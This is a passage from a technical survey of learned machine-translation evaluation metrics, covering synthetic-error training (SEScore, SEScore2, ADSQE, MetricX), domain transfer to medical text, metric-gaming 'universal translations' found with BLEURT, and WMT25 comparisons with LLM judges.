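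Explanations are one way to get more out of a teacher. Ghari, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Distillation for Human-Aligned LLM-Judges*, had GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, assess each text on several criteria and give short reasons. They trained one copy of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model to write such explanations and another to predict the human rating from the text and the explanation. They then improved the first copy by reinforcement learning. The reward for an explanation *e* of a text with human rating *r* is

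$$R(e) = \log P(r \mid \text{text}, e)$$

where *P* comes from the rating model. If one explanation leads the rating model to give the true rating a probability of 0.6 and another leads to 0.2, the rewards are −0.51 and −1.61. The explainer therefore moves away from copying the teacher and towards whatever helps to predict people.

| Scorer | Summary accuracy | Safety conversations | Book ratings |
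|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B (teacher) | 0.374 | 0.557 | 0.154 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.399 | 0.522 | 0.165 |
| 9-billion model, ratings only | 0.232 | 0.592 | 0.255 |
| With the teacher's style of explanation | 0.426 | 0.561 | 0.217 |
| With reinforcement learning | 0.434 | 0.607 | 0.288 |

The figures are Kendall correlations with human ratings. The final student beat its teacher on all three tasks, but it had trained on ratings for each kind of task, while the teacher had only a prompt. The row for ratings only is the better comparison. Explanations nearly doubled the correlation on summaries, where Ghari and colleagues trained on Reddit posts and tested on news articles. The explanations added only 0.015 on the safety conversations, where training and test data came from the same collection. The teacher mostly contributed general knowledge that carried over to a new kind of text,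 while the ratings taught the student how these particular people judge.

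## Synthetic errors of known severity, 2022 to 2026

A metric trained to predict another metric's scores, such as BLEU's, also learns that metric's systematic mistakes. Xu, Tuan and colleagues (2022) raised this objection to BLEURT in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, arguing that labels borrowed from earlier metrics and other tasks limit the quality and precision of its pre-training. They trained their own metric, SEScore, on sentences damaged step by step, using the total severity of the damage as the label.

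The scoring comes from MQM, which subtracts 1 point for each minor error and 5 for each major one, so a translation with no errors scores 0 and worse translations score lower.

### SEScore: edit, judge, add up

SEScore starts from ordinary sentences and uses four kinds of edit.

| Edit | What happens | Error it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | one language model adds a word, or another adds a phrase | added content |
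| Deletion | a short run of tokens disappears, 1.5 tokens on average | omission |
| Replacement | a language model rewrites one token or a short run | mistranslation |
| Swap | two words at most four positions apart change places | faulty grammar |

The deletions are much milder than BLEURT's word dropping, which removed about half the words on average. One sentence can receive up to five edits, because real output often contains several errors. The program records which tokens it has changed so that a later edit can't overwrite an earlier one. The pseudocode draws the number of edits from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 5. Such a draw would exceed five more than a third of the time, so the program presumably caps it at five.

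After each edit, an entailment model compares the sentence just before the edit, *z*ᵢ₋₁, with the sentence just after it, *z*ᵢ. It estimates the probability *ρ* that the first implies the second, and then the probability that the second implies the first. The severity of the edit is

$$S(z_{i-1}, z_i) = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if } \rho(z_{i-1}, z_i) \ge 0.9 \text{ and } \rho(z_i, z_{i-1}) \ge 0.9 \\ -5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

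and the label for the finished candidate is the sum over all its edits, which lies between −25 and 0.

The table follows one invented sentence through one major and two minor errors. The probabilities are invented too.

| Step | Sentence | Forward | Backward | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Engineers repaired the old bridge before winter arrived | – | – | – |
| Delete *the* | Engineers repaired old bridge before winter arrived | 0.98 | 0.97 | −1 |
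| Replace *repaired* | Engineers demolished old bridge before winter arrived | 0.02 | 0.01 | −5 |
| Swap the last two words | Engineers demolished old bridge before arrived winter | 0.95 | 0.94 | −1 |

The label is −1 − 5 − 1 = −7. The model learns to predict this score with the first sentence as the reference and the last as the candidate.

SEScore compares each version of the sentence with the one before it. The swapped sentence no longer agrees with the original, because the engineers now demolish the bridge. If SEScore compared every version with the original, it would also count the harmless swap as major, and the label would be −11.

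Because the check runs in both directions, it also detects omissions, such as a missing *before winter arrived*, and counts them as major errors. BLEURT's one-way entailment signal could not detect them. But the rule gives the same penalty for omitting the detail about winter as for changing *repaired* to *demolished*. It also deducts at least one point for every edit, even replacing *arrived* with *came*, so SEScore's training data contain almost no reworded candidates with a perfect score. BLEURT's back-translated pairs, by contrast, included many good paraphrases.

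Xu and colleagues made 120,000 examples each in English and German from news text, far fewer than BLEURT's 6.5 million pairs. The process takes about six hours per language on one graphics card. SEScore's network has much the same design as COMET's but does not use the source text. They did not train SEScore on human ratings, but they set the 0.9 threshold to match human judgements of severity on validation data and chose the final model by its agreement with MQM ratings of translated TED talks.

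### How SEScore compares

The table gives segment-level Kendall correlations with MQM ratings.

| Metric | Trained on ratings | English–German 2020 | English–German 2021 | Chinese–English 2020 | Chinese–English 2021 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | no | 0.166 | 0.063 | 0.228 | 0.092 | 0.137 |
| BLEURT | yes | 0.229 | 0.052 | 0.218 | 0.078 | 0.144 |
| COMET | yes | 0.283 | 0.103 | 0.256 | 0.114 | 0.189 |
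| SEScore, all errors count 1 | no | 0.249 | 0.103 | 0.234 | 0.097 | 0.171 |
| SEScore | no | 0.273 | 0.139 | 0.261 | 0.108 | 0.195 |

SEScore beat BERTScore and BLEURT on all four tests. It beat COMET, which was trained on hundreds of thousands of ratings, on two of the four. When scoring whole systems, SEScore had a higher Pearson correlation than BLEURT on all four tests and a higher one than COMET on three.

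Without synthetic training, the same network averages 0.089 when it compares sentence vectors directly. Counting errors without weighting them therefore accounts for about three quarters of the gain, and severity accounts for the rest. Severity matters much more when ranking translation systems. On Chinese to English in 2020, the system-level correlation was −0.058 with equal weights and 0.684 with the two severity levels. Equal weights make a system with many trivial errors look worse than one with a few disastrous errors.

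Xu and colleagues also trained SEScore on one kind of edit at a time. Replacement and deletion helped most and insertion least, probably because a language model that sees the whole sentence tends to insert something that fits. Swaps alone came within 0.01 of the full set of edits on Chinese to English but did only moderately well on English to German.

Xu and colleagues also trained separate versions of SEScore for two other tasks, using 30,000 and 40,000 sentences from each task's own training text. On the WebNLG descriptions of data, SEScore reached 0.399, against 0.396 for BERTScore and 0.369 for MoverScore. On image captions, its system-level correlation with human marks for correctness was 0.781, against 0.644 for BERTScore with IDF weights and 0.720 for LEIC, a trained caption metric. LEIC's earlier figure of 0.939 is for a different human measure. Xu and colleagues did not run BLEURT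 on either task.

SEScore has trouble with punctuation, because the entailment model's training data hardly cover it, and with long passages, where a single error gets lost among many correct words. Xu and colleagues found the same weaknesses in BERTScore and COMET.

### SEScore2: mistakes taken from similar sentences

In SEScore, language models choose the new words, so the errors are biased towards words those models favour. Random edits avoid this but produce broken text that modern systems rarely write. *SESCORE2* (Xu, Qian and colleagues, 2022) took the new words from other sentences that people had written.

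The procedure starts with a sentence from a translation corpus, called the anchor, and uses sentence vectors to find its 128 nearest neighbours among tens of millions of news and Wikipedia sentences. It picks one neighbour at random from those that are close enough and lists the insertions, deletions and replacements that would turn the anchor into it. It adds some random word drops, selects five edits from the list, and applies a random subset of them.

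Suppose the anchor is *Engineers repaired the old bridge before winter arrived* and the neighbour is *Engineers closed the old bridge before the winter arrived*. Replacing *repaired* with *closed* in the anchor produces a fluent sentence with a plausible mistake, and adding *the* before *winter* produces a slightly odd one. Both edits come from the neighbour, so no model has to generate them.

SEScore2 judges severity without an entailment model. For an insertion or replacement, it hides the new words, and a multilingual network estimates their probability from the rest of the candidate and the anchor's translation in another language. The error is minor if the average probability is at least 0.1 and major otherwise. The German translation of the example says that the engineers repaired the bridge, so *closed* might get 0.001, a major error. *The* might get 0.3, a minor error, since German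 has an article there. Together the two errors give a label of −6. For a deletion, severity depends on the highest TF-IDF weight among the lost words. Rare, informative words have high weights, so dropping *bridge* is major and dropping *the* is minor.

This test measures how expected a word is, so a correct but unusual synonym can fall below 0.1 and incur a five-point penalty. The test also needs translated text, so SEScore2 cannot estimate severity for languages that lack it.

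Xu and colleagues trained SEScore2 on about 13 million pairs per language, starting from RemBERT, the network that Pu and colleagues had used as a teacher. Accuracy rose steeply up to a million pairs and very little between three and four million. The table shows segment-level Kendall correlations on four tasks.

| Metric | Chinese–English | German–English | English–German | Speech, English–Japanese | Data to text | Dialogue |
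|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.248 | 0.205 | 0.179 | 0.213 | 0.154 | 0.171 |
| BLEURT | 0.291 | 0.266 | 0.252 | 0.463 | 0.168 | 0.229 |
| COMET | 0.290 | 0.250 | 0.249 | 0.405 | – | – |
| SEScore | 0.281 | 0.249 | 0.226 | 0.361 | 0.155 | 0.205 |
| SEScore2 | 0.310 | 0.250 | 0.243 | 0.458 | 0.182 | 0.233 |

SEScore2 beat BERTScore and SEScore in every column. It scored higher than BLEURT in three columns and lower in three, and the two averages are 0.279 and 0.278. This is a tie, but a strong result for SEScore2, which used no human ratings, while BLEURT used five years of them.

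BLEURT looked much weaker in the earlier SEScore paper. On English to German in 2021, that paper reported 0.052 for BLEURT and 0.139 for SEScore, while the SEScore2 paper reports 0.252 and 0.226. The test data, the calculation or the version of BLEURT must have differed. Xu and colleagues called BLEURT an English-oriented metric in the SEScore paper, so it may have been at a disadvantage on German there, and the second comparison is probably fairer.

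### What human ratings add and take away

Xu and colleagues then fine-tuned SEScore2 on 350,000 English and 59,000 German ratings, all of news translations. They tested it on news and on TED talks, whose language is more conversational.

| Metric | News | TED talks |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.232 | 0.194 |
| SEScore | 0.273 | 0.235 |
| BLEURT | 0.305 | 0.243 |
| COMET | 0.300 | 0.240 |
| SEScore2 | 0.287 | 0.265 |
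| SEScore2, fine-tuned on news ratings | 0.312 | 0.229 |

Fine-tuning produced the best metric for news, but on TED talks the metric fell from first place to below SEScore. Every metric trained on ratings lost more from news to TED talks than SEScore2 did. Sellam and colleagues had hoped synthetic pairs would prevent this domain drift, but here the synthetic stage did not protect the model once it was fine-tuned on news ratings. Users with ratings for their kind of text should fine-tune, and users without them may do better to stop at the synthetic stage.

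Xu and colleagues found that taking edits from neighbours instead of random tokens improved the correlation by 114%. The severity labels improved it by about 7% on news and 18% on TED talks. These gains are only indirect evidence that the labels are accurate, because nobody has checked the labels themselves. The published MQM annotations aren't a clean test of whether a single edit is minor or major, because the translations they mark often contain several errors.

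### Errors written to order

With a large language model, a developer can reverse the procedure by choosing the label first and having the model produce an error to fit it. *INSTRUCTSCORE* (2023) gave GPT-4 a sentence and the number, types and severities of the errors to introduce, and GPT-4 returned the damaged text with an explanation of each error. GPT-4 also reworded the original sentence to serve as the reference. Otherwise the reference and the candidate would be identical except for the errors, and the student could just look for differences. The training data therefore includes good paraphrases, which SEScore's lacked, as long as GPT-4 follows the instructions.

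Geng, Lai and colleagues argued in *Alleviating Distribution Shift in Synthetic Data for Machine Translation Quality Estimation* (2025) that such errors are fluent but unnatural, unlike those a good translation system makes. They criticized MQMQE on similar grounds. This earlier method hides random stretches of a translation and fills them with poor alternatives from a translation model. They said the results read badly and the random stretches cut through phrases that a human annotator would mark as a whole.

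Their own method, ADSQE, lets a translation model write the candidate but makes it keep each reference word to which it gives a high enough probability. The program can then treat the words that match the reference as correct. A second translation model grades the rest: the less probable it finds a word, the more severe the error. The last step widens each error to the shortest complete phrase that contains it. The score is

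$$s = 1 - \frac{n_{\text{minor}} + 5\,n_{\text{major}} + 10\,n_{\text{critical}}}{n}$$

where *n* is the length of the translation. One major and two minor errors give 0.125 in an eight-word sentence and 0.65 in a 20-word one, while SEScore's label is −7 for both.

Geng and colleagues needed two models because a translation model is overconfident about its own output. BLEURT used French likelihoods to guard against the same problem.

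Without human ratings, ADSQE had a Spearman correlation of 0.358 with MQM scores on English to German in 2023, against 0.241 for MQMQE and 0.121 for InstructScore. On Chinese to English, the figures were 0.375, 0.065 and 0.305. After fine-tuning on human ratings, ADSQE reached 0.432 on English to German and 0.464 on Chinese to English, ahead of CometKiwi's 0.405 and 0.404, although CometKiwi's network is about seven times as large. None of these metrics uses a reference at test time. The comparison with InstructScore doesn't settle whether GPT-4's errors are unnatural, because the version of InstructScore tested was trained on only the 10,000 examples that its developers had released.

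### MetricX: a few extreme examples among the ratings

Synthetic pairs play a much smaller role in Google's MetricX, which trains first on direct assessments and then on MQM ratings. They correct particular faults that the ratings leave behind. *MetricX-23* (Juraska, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2023) reports one such fault, found with DEMETR, a collection of translation pairs in which one is known to be better. After training on direct assessments, the metric scored the reference above a machine translation in only 31% of cases, even though it scored the reference by comparing it with itself.

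Juraska and colleagues added copies of the reference labeled with the highest possible score, like the perfect pairs in BLEURT-20, and empty candidates labeled with the lowest. These labels need a scale with a fixed minimum and maximum, so they clipped the standardized direct assessment scores, which ranged from about −17 to 5, to between −1 and 1.

They tried adding synthetic examples equal to 0.4%, 1% and 2% of the roughly one million direct assessments. The DEMETR score rose to almost 100%, but agreement with people on single segments slowly fell as the share grew, and they settled on 1%, or about 10,000 examples. For the roughly 114,000 MQM ratings, they chose 2%. Training on those ratings alone gave 80% to 90% on DEMETR. Adding the synthetic examples raised this to nearly 99% and improved the correlations, by up to 5% on segments.

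The next table shows the results of combining the two stages. Accuracy here is the percentage of translation pairs that the metric orders as people do, with ties taken into account.

| Stage with synthetic examples | Reference scored higher (DEMETR) | Accuracy, English–German | Accuracy, Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 46.2% | 61.5% | 54.1% |
| Direct assessments only | 82.0% | 61.5% | 53.7% |
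| MQM only | 91.9% | 61.6% | 54.1% |
| Both | 97.5% | 61.4% | 53.6% |

When the metric was trained without synthetic examples, the first stage, on direct assessments, left a fault that the MQM stage only partly removed. Adding a few thousand synthetic examples late in training removed most of it without reducing accuracy. Juraska and colleagues submitted this version to the 2023 competition and tried synthetic examples in both stages only after the deadline.

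*MetricX-24* (Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to seven kinds of failure, each labelled by a fixed rule, including translations that leave out or add material, fluent text unrelated to the source, and missing punctuation. Synthetic examples were again rare, from one per 100 ordinary examples to one per 5,000. The metric remained weak on missing punctuation and on candidates that match the reference exactly, although the 2023 examples were meant to fix the latter. According to the model's documentation, Google's *MetricX-24 (XXL)*, the version released afterwards also used perfect translations several sentences long, presumably to stop the metric from marking a text down for its length.

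*MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) introduces MetricX-25, which is built on Google's Gemma 3 and keeps a small share of the 2024 synthetic examples in both training stages. Its human ratings now cover whole paragraphs, where the error points can exceed the old maximum of 25, but the synthetic labels are still capped at 25. Juraska and colleagues consider this acceptable because most of the synthetic examples are single sentences. MetricX-25 agreed with people on segments better than MetricX-24 did, with agreement rising from 53.9% to 57.7% on Japanese to Chinese. The network, the input and the training recipe all changed together, so the gain can't be attributed to the synthetic examples.

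Krahn and Fosler-Lussier based HydraQE's corruptions on MetricX's and made nearly all of them severe. They did so because the ratings they had were mostly high, metrics often miss omissions and fluent unrelated text, and small corruptions are hard to label by rule. Changing one or two words may reverse a sentence's meaning or leave it intact, and SEScore and SEScore2 depend on telling those cases apart automatically.

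### The telephone method

*Evaluating Language Translation Models by Playing Telephone* (Saba and Skiena, 2025) translates a sentence between languages for 18 rounds so that errors build up on their own. Either three translation models take turns, or one model moves through three languages. These languages are either closely related, such as Czech, Polish and Russian, or distant, such as Czech, Japanese and Pashto.

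The method started from 114,864 sentences in 36 language pairs and produced about a million training examples. Their labels start from xCOMET, the metric that served as teacher for xCOMET-lite. Saba and Skiena did not use its scores directly. For each sentence *i* they averaged the scores over all rounds and standardized the average across sentences, which gives *z*ᵢ, a measure of how well that sentence survives translation. For each round *j* they computed the mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* over all sentences. The label is

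$$r_i^{(j)} = \mu^{(j)} + z_i\,\sigma^{(j)}$$

Suppose the scores in round 2 average 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and those in round 9 average 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.15. A fragile sentence with *z* = −1 is labelled 0.70 in round 2 and 0.40 in round 9. Even if xCOMET had given its second-round translation 0.90, the label would still be 0.70, because the formula uses only the sentence's average and the round. The label depends partly on xCOMET's scores and partly on the number of translation rounds. The formula is based on the assumptions that each round makes the text worse and that a difficult sentence is equally difficult in every round.

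The table compares the metrics on MQM ratings, averaged over three language pairs. The first two columns are correlations, the third is the share of translation pairs that the metric ranks in the same order as human raters, and the fourth is a similar figure for whole systems.

| Metric | Pearson | Spearman | Pairs of translations | Systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET, trained on direct assessments | 0.410 | 0.430 | 0.508 | 0.881 |
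| xCOMET | 0.514 | 0.506 | 0.537 | 0.782 |
| Telephone, synthetic stage only | 0.484 | 0.466 | 0.514 | 0.772 |
| Telephone, then MQM ratings | 0.604 | 0.516 | 0.522 | 0.781 |

The fine-tuned model's main result is a Pearson correlation of 0.604, against 0.514 for xCOMET. Its lead on the other three measures is small or absent, and on English to German it trails xCOMET even on Pearson, at 0.523 against 0.532. Most of the gain comes from English to Russian, where it scored 0.696 and xCOMET 0.455. Saba and Skiena drew the 104,800 fine-tuning ratings and the test ratings from the same collection, and they did not train a model on the fine-tuning ratings alone, so the synthetic stage may have contributed little to the lead.

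Without fine-tuning, the telephone model performs slightly worse than xCOMET, as one would expect of its student model. It also learned indirectly from human ratings, because xCOMET was trained on them.

Saba and Skiena also tested how often a metric scores an earlier round above a later one. For translations by Gemma, a model trained on raw xCOMET scores did so in 69% of comparisons between rounds 2 and 3, one trained on the refined labels in 75%, and one trained only on the average score for each round in 79%. The last model did best, despite having no information about individual sentences, because it was trained on the differences between rounds that the test measures. The result confirms that the models can recognize accumulated damage, but it is weak evidence of how well they judge ordinary translations.

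Saba and Skiena acknowledge that any bias or blind spot in xCOMET passes into the labels. They add that repeated translation mostly changes words and grammar, so the data may contain few coherence errors or cultural misunderstandings.

### Borrowed and built-in labels

A score borrowed from an existing metric inherits that metric's errors, but it is computed on the finished text. A label built from the inserted errors is computed on the list of edits, so it is correct only if the severities of separate errors can be added together. If the reference is *The bridge is not safe*, deleting *not* reverses the meaning and subtracts five points. Replacing *safe* with *dangerous* reverses it again and subtracts five more. The result, *The bridge is dangerous*, means the same as the reference but has a label of −10.

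Such exact cancellations are presumably rare. A more general problem is that five minor slips count as much as one reversal of meaning, though readers may not consider them equally serious. MQM weights errors the same way, so tests against MQM ratings can't reveal this problem. Those tests may even favour SEScore, whose training targets are calculated with the same weights, over BLEURT and the older COMET models, which were trained on people's overall impressions.

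Built-in labels also depend on other models. SEScore relies on an entailment model for each severity, SEScore2 on a multilingual language model, and ADSQE on a translation model. BLEURT used an entailment model too, but to grade the whole sentence pair, whereas SEScore uses one only to judge whether a single small edit changed the meaning. That narrower judgment is easier to make, but each mistake shifts the label by four points.

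The remaining assumption is that the synthetic errors resemble real mistakes. The gap between random and retrieved edits in SEScore2 suggests that this matters a great deal. *North Small Translate* (2026), a translation model that also marks errors, avoids the assumption by using errors that translation systems actually made. Training on human annotations alone had barely improved on the baseline, possibly because the annotators were inconsistent, so the labels again come from another model, a strong judge that marked and scored the errors.

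## How far the metrics transfer, 2021 to 2026

Most results up to this point come from researchers who tested their own metric on WMT data, which also supplied the training ratings. Other groups have since tested the metrics on medical texts, trained translation systems to score well on them, compared them with LLM judges, and used them to score answers and summaries.

### Medical abstracts

In 2022 the WMT organizers recommended metrics fine-tuned on ratings partly because they seemed robust across domains. Zouhar, Ding and colleagues doubted this in *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains* (2024). WMT's domains, such as news, recur from year to year, so the test texts resemble the training texts.

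Zouhar and colleagues' test uses the output of 21 systems from WMT's 2021 biomedical task, in which systems translate academic abstracts. Non-native writers or even machines may have written some of the original references, so the researchers commissioned new ones from professional translators. Linguists with medical experience then made about 25,000 MQM judgments in 11 language directions.

A metric's correlation can differ between two test sets just because the translations in one are easier to tell apart. Zouhar and colleagues therefore used the average of BLEU, chrF and TER, which count shared words or characters, as a baseline and measured each metric's lead over it. The table gives Kendall correlations for single segments, from which the leads are calculated.

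| Metric | Trained on WMT ratings | WMT | Medical | Lead on WMT | Lead on medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of BLEU, chrF and TER | no | 0.142 | 0.168 | – | – |
| BERTScore | no | 0.216 | 0.227 | 0.074 | 0.059 |
| Prism, based on a paraphrasing model | no | 0.216 | 0.242 | 0.074 | 0.074 |
| COMET 2021, direct assessments | yes | 0.309 | 0.284 | 0.167 | 0.116 |
| COMET 2021, MQM version | yes | 0.328 | 0.249 | 0.186 | 0.081 |
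| BLEURT | yes | 0.214 | 0.100 | 0.072 | −0.068 |
| GEMBA, a prompt for a closed LLM | unknown | 0.280 | 0.159 | 0.138 | −0.009 |

Among the metrics trained on WMT ratings, BLEURT's performance dropped the most between WMT data and medical abstracts. It matched BERTScore on WMT data, but its correlation on medical abstracts was less than half of BERTScore's. COMET lost part of its lead but remained the best metric on medical text. It would therefore still be a good choice among existing metrics for a new domain, though its advantage would be smaller than WMT results suggest.

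The size of the loss depends on the baseline, which is less steady than the method assumes. BLEU's correlation rose from 0.134 to 0.213 between the two test sets, while TER's fell from 0.140 to 0.100. With TER alone as the baseline, the lead of the COMET model trained on direct assessments would grow slightly, from 0.169 to 0.184, but BLEURT's would still disappear. The test sets also differ in their languages, with three translation directions in the WMT set and eleven in the medical set. Zouhar and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions depend on the baseline and on a single new domain.

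They then looked for the cause by retraining COMET. If the model starts with a general ability and loses it as it specializes in WMT text, its medical score should first rise and then fall. After one pass through the direct assessments, COMET scored 0.324 on WMT and 0.282 on medical text. After another pass, through WMT's MQM ratings, it scored 0.333 and 0.280. The gap was there from the start, and further training barely changed it.

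The narrow range of COMET's training ratings held it back on medical text. Its design and its underlying network, XLM-RoBERTa, can handle such text. When Zouhar and colleagues trained the network further on medical text, BERTScore improved because it uses the network's vectors directly, but COMET did not. Adding medical ratings to COMET's training worked much better. Its correlation on medical text rose from 0.287 to 0.313 with 1,000 of these ratings, and to 0.328 with 6,000.

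This study includes no such experiment for BLEURT. It presumably tested BLEURT-20, since the test includes translation out of English. BLEURT-20 skipped the original BLEURT's synthetic stage, so the Wikipedia pairs can't have caused its failure on medical text, and the failure doesn't show whether those pairs would have helped. The most direct evidence on that question is SEScore2's result on TED talks, where the version trained only on synthetic pairs beat the one fine-tuned on news ratings. Both studies suggest that the weakness comes from the ratings.

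A later test, *LocQE* (2026), suggests that the pattern is not the same in every domain. It covers localisation, the adaptation of products and their texts to local markets. The neural metrics it tested agreed with human judgements to a very similar degree, while metrics based on surface wording did substantially better than in earlier studies.

### A sentence that fits every reference

Developers also use metrics as training targets. In minimum risk training, a translation system generates several candidates for each source sentence, a metric scores them, and training shifts probability towards the candidates with high scores. The quantity to minimize is the expected penalty,

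$$\mathcal{R}(\theta) = \sum_{(x,y)}\ \sum_{\hat y} P(\hat y \mid x;\theta)\,\Delta(\hat y, y)$$

where *x* is a source sentence, *y* its reference, *ŷ* a candidate, *θ* the system's parameters, and Δ a penalty that is large when the metric's score is low.

Suppose a system is trained to minimize a penalty of 1 minus the metric's score. It gives a sound translation a probability of 0.9 and an irrelevant sentence a probability of 0.1, and the metric scores them 0.80 and 0.87. The expected penalty is 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.13 = 0.193. Reversing the two probabilities lowers it to 0.137, so the system learns to write the irrelevant sentence and its metric score rises.

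Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, used this process to search for weaknesses in metrics. They trained ordinary translation systems in six language directions, then continued training each one against a single metric, with 12 candidates per sentence. The table shows how much the other metrics had changed on English to German when the target metric peaked. A fall of more than 100% means the score became negative.

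| Training target | BLEU | BERTScore | BLEURT | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | +0.7% | +4.6% |
| COMET | −14.8% | −3.0% | +1.7% | +13.4% |
| BLEURT | −100% | −107% | +15.0% | −435% |
| BARTScore | −100% | −177% | −80% | −574% |

For 689 of the 3,003 test sentences, the system trained against BLEURT produced the same garbled German hotel review, praising the location and the helpful staff, instead of a translation. For another 386, it produced a copy that differed in one capital letter. BLEURT gave this review 0.87 when the reference was *123*, 0.90 when it was the single letter *a*, and 0.83 when it was a sentence wishing the reader sunshine. Yan and colleagues call such a text a universal translation.

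Early in the training run, before the system collapsed, COMET and another trained metric improved along with BLEURT. COMET's score peaked after 550 steps, while BLEURT's kept rising for 5,750. A developer who watched only BLEURT would have kept the collapsed system as the best version.

### Where the hotel review came from

Yan and colleagues traced the hotel review to the translation system's training data, which contains many near-identical hotel reviews. Minimum risk training can reward only sentences the system already generates, and this system generated hotel reviews easily. This explains why the system produced a hotel review but not why BLEURT scored it highly. The German-to-English system was trained on the same sentence pairs, yet optimizing BLEURT caused no collapse there. In all three directions into English, the other learned metrics rose along with BLEURT. The flaw therefore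 seems to lie more in how BLEURT scores German and Chinese, where optimizing it caused severe drops, than in the translation data.

They also suggest that BLEURT's large amount of synthetic training data may have made the problem worse, because such data can add noise. They did not test this explanation, and it fits the original BLEURT better than BLEURT-20, the version they used. The synthetic pairs in BLEURT-20 probably contributed in a different way. Their bad candidates were strings of random tokens, which teach a model to reject gibberish but not mostly readable text on the wrong subject. Human ratings don't teach a model to reject such text either, since nearly every rated candidate is an attempt to translate its source. Google later added fluent, unrelated text to the synthetic examples for MetricX-24, which covers this gap.

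BARTScore, which scores a text by the probability a BART network assigns to it, collapsed too, although it uses no human ratings. The German-to-English output it favoured was *Mallorca!* repeated many times. COMET and UniTE, which are both trained on human ratings, did not collapse. One version of UniTE reads only the reference and the candidate, as BLEURT does, so the missing source sentence can't be the whole explanation for BLEURT's collapse. No two models in the study differ only in the synthetic data or only in the ratings, so the collapse can't be attributed to either stage from this experiment.

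### Two remedies, and a metric at work in training

Yan and colleagues tried two ways of keeping the translation system honest. One mixes minimum risk training with the ordinary training loss, which rewards the system for predicting each word of the reference:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{MRT}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}$$

The best results came with *λ* at 0.4 or 0.6, where BLEU and BERTScore held steady while scores on the trained metrics rose. The other remedy is to train on two metrics at once. Training on BLEURT and BERTScore together avoided the collapse, and training on BLEURT and COMET together raised COMET and UniTE scores by about 14.5%.

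The entropy of the system's outputs, which measures how varied they are, confirmed that the repeated sentences had gone. If all 3,003 outputs differ, the entropy is log₂ 3003 = 11.55. The system trained on BLEURT alone had an entropy of 6.58, about the same as if it had used 96 sentences equally often. Training on either pair of metrics brought the entropy back to 11.55. Both remedies change how the translation system is trained but leave BLEURT as it was, so BLEURT would still give the hotel review a high score.

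Learned metrics are now used in building large translation models. *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes how Google's translation team used MetricX-24 to select synthetic training data, aiming for up to 10,000 examples per language pair. The team had Gemini 2.5 Flash translate about a million source texts per pair twice, once choosing the most likely words and once sampling, and scored both versions with MetricX-24 without a reference. It kept the sources for which the sampled version improved most on the other, generated 128 translations of each, and used MetricX-24 to pick the best.

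MetricX-24 also served as a reward in the reinforcement learning that followed, along with a model that marks MQM errors, a judge of naturalness, a general reward model and chrF. Combining rewards follows the same logic as the second remedy, although the team does not present it as a defence against universal translations.

The MetricX-24 score improved more than the human one. On a test covering 55 language pairs, the largest model's MetricX-24 penalty was 23.5% lower than that of the Gemma 3 model it came from, but MetricX-24 had been used to choose its training data and supply its rewards. The COMET-22 score, which was not used in training, also improved, from 83.1 to 84.4. When professional translators marked errors in ten language pairs, the average penalty was about 9% lower for the new model, at 5.85 compared with 6.43. The tests use different texts and languages, so the percentages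 are only roughly comparable.

The metric and human raters differ most clearly on English to German, where MetricX-24's penalty fell from 1.63 to 1.19 while the human raters' penalty went from 2.2 to 2.3. Japanese to English translation got worse, from 11.6 to 13.4, because the new model mistranslated more names. Yan and colleagues cite an earlier finding that COMET is insensitive to names and numbers. If MetricX-24 shares that weakness, optimizing for its score would do little to discourage such errors, but Google's team did not test this explanation.

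### Trained metrics and LLM judges in 2025

Evaluation gets harder as more systems are tuned to metrics. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), the organizers warned that their automatic ranking might favour systems that use metrics to choose among their own outputs. The effect was large enough to interfere with the comparison of the metrics.

Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, compared 48 automatic scorers on 16 language pairs. BLEURT was not among them. The texts were longer than in earlier years, and a program had selected them for difficulty. The table covers the 14 language pairs with references. The system column shows how closely comparisons between pairs of translation systems based on a scorer's results match those based on human ratings. The segment column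 gives the share of pairs of translations of the same source that a scorer ranks in the same order as humans, with an allowance for ties. The last column repeats the system measure after the organizers removed the translation systems most likely to have trained on a metric.

| Scorer | Kind | Systems | Segments | Systems, reduced set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | LLM with a prompt | 0.849 | 0.489 | 0.840 |
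| TASER with reference | OpenAI's o3 with a prompt | 0.846 | 0.549 | 0.840 |
| Claude 4 | LLM with a prompt | 0.833 | 0.352 | 0.834 |
| YiSi-1 | fixed rule on vectors | 0.791 | 0.558 | 0.789 |
| chrF | shared characters | 0.789 | 0.554 | 0.786 |
| BERTScore | fixed rule on vectors | 0.770 | 0.553 | 0.764 |
| MetricX-25 with reference | trained on ratings | 0.727 | 0.539 | 0.749 |
| COMET-22 | trained on ratings | 0.709 | 0.539 | 0.770 |
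| COMETKiwi | trained on ratings, no reference | 0.526 | 0.484 | 0.551 |
| Sentinel-cand | trained, reads only the candidate | 0.572 | 0.494 | 0.684 |

LLM judges were best at comparing whole systems, and the old untrained metrics were best at ranking individual translations. The metrics trained on ratings led in neither task. Lavie and colleagues call this surprising after trained metrics had won for several years. They mention harder and longer texts, fewer segments and a wider range of languages as possible reasons, and say the result needs more analysis.

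Systems tuned to trained metrics explain part of those metrics' weak results. Without these systems, COMET-22's system score rose by 0.06 to 0.769, the same as BLEU's, while the scores of chrF, BERTScore and GPT-4.1 barely changed. So the trained metrics did worse partly because systems had been tuned to them, but they also had some other weakness on this material.

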